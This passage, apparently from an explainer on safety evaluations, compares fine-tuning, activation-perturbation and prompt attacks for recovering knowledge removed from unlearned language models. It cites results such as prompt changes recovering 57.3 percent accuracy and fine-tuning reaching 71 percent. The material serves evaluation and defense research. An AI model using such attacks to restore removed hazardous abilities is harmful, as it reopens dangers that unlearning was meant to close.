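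Running both tests is most useful when their results differ. If fine-tuning restores knowledge but the activation test does not, the search for a perturbation may have failed, or recovery may require changes in several layers. To narrow down the cause, an evaluator could measure how far fine-tuning moved the pre-activations on the test questions and allow activation perturbations of the same size. Neither Che and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues did this.

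### Why passing is not a guarantee

When a model's weights are public, a successful tampering test is direct evidence of danger, because anyone can make the same change. The evidence is indirect for a model available only through prompts, because prompts may be unable to produce the harmful activation and users may be unable to fine-tune the model. In either case, a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, since another search might succeed.

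Prompt tests have the same weakness. The best input attack by Che and colleagues raised their ELM model to only 38 percent, while fine-tuning raised it to 71 percent. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, recovered 57.3 percent accuracy from an ELM model with a simple change to the prompt. The two models may not be identical, but the gap between 38 and 57.3 percent shows how easily a small set of prompts can miss a vulnerability.

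For this reason, Casper (2025) argues in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the study, that evaluators should fine-tune even closed models. If fine-tuning brings out harmful abilities at least as well as any other method, a model that resists it should also resist prompts, and its developer could use this to argue that the model is safe to release. The five exceptions for the institute's private attack and the results for Cascade show that fine-tuning is usually, but not always, at least as effective as other methods. The argument is also hard to use in practice, because every unlearned model that kept its general abilities failed the fine-tuning test. Casper estimates that the best defenses available in mid-2025 could withstand dozens of fine-tuning examples.
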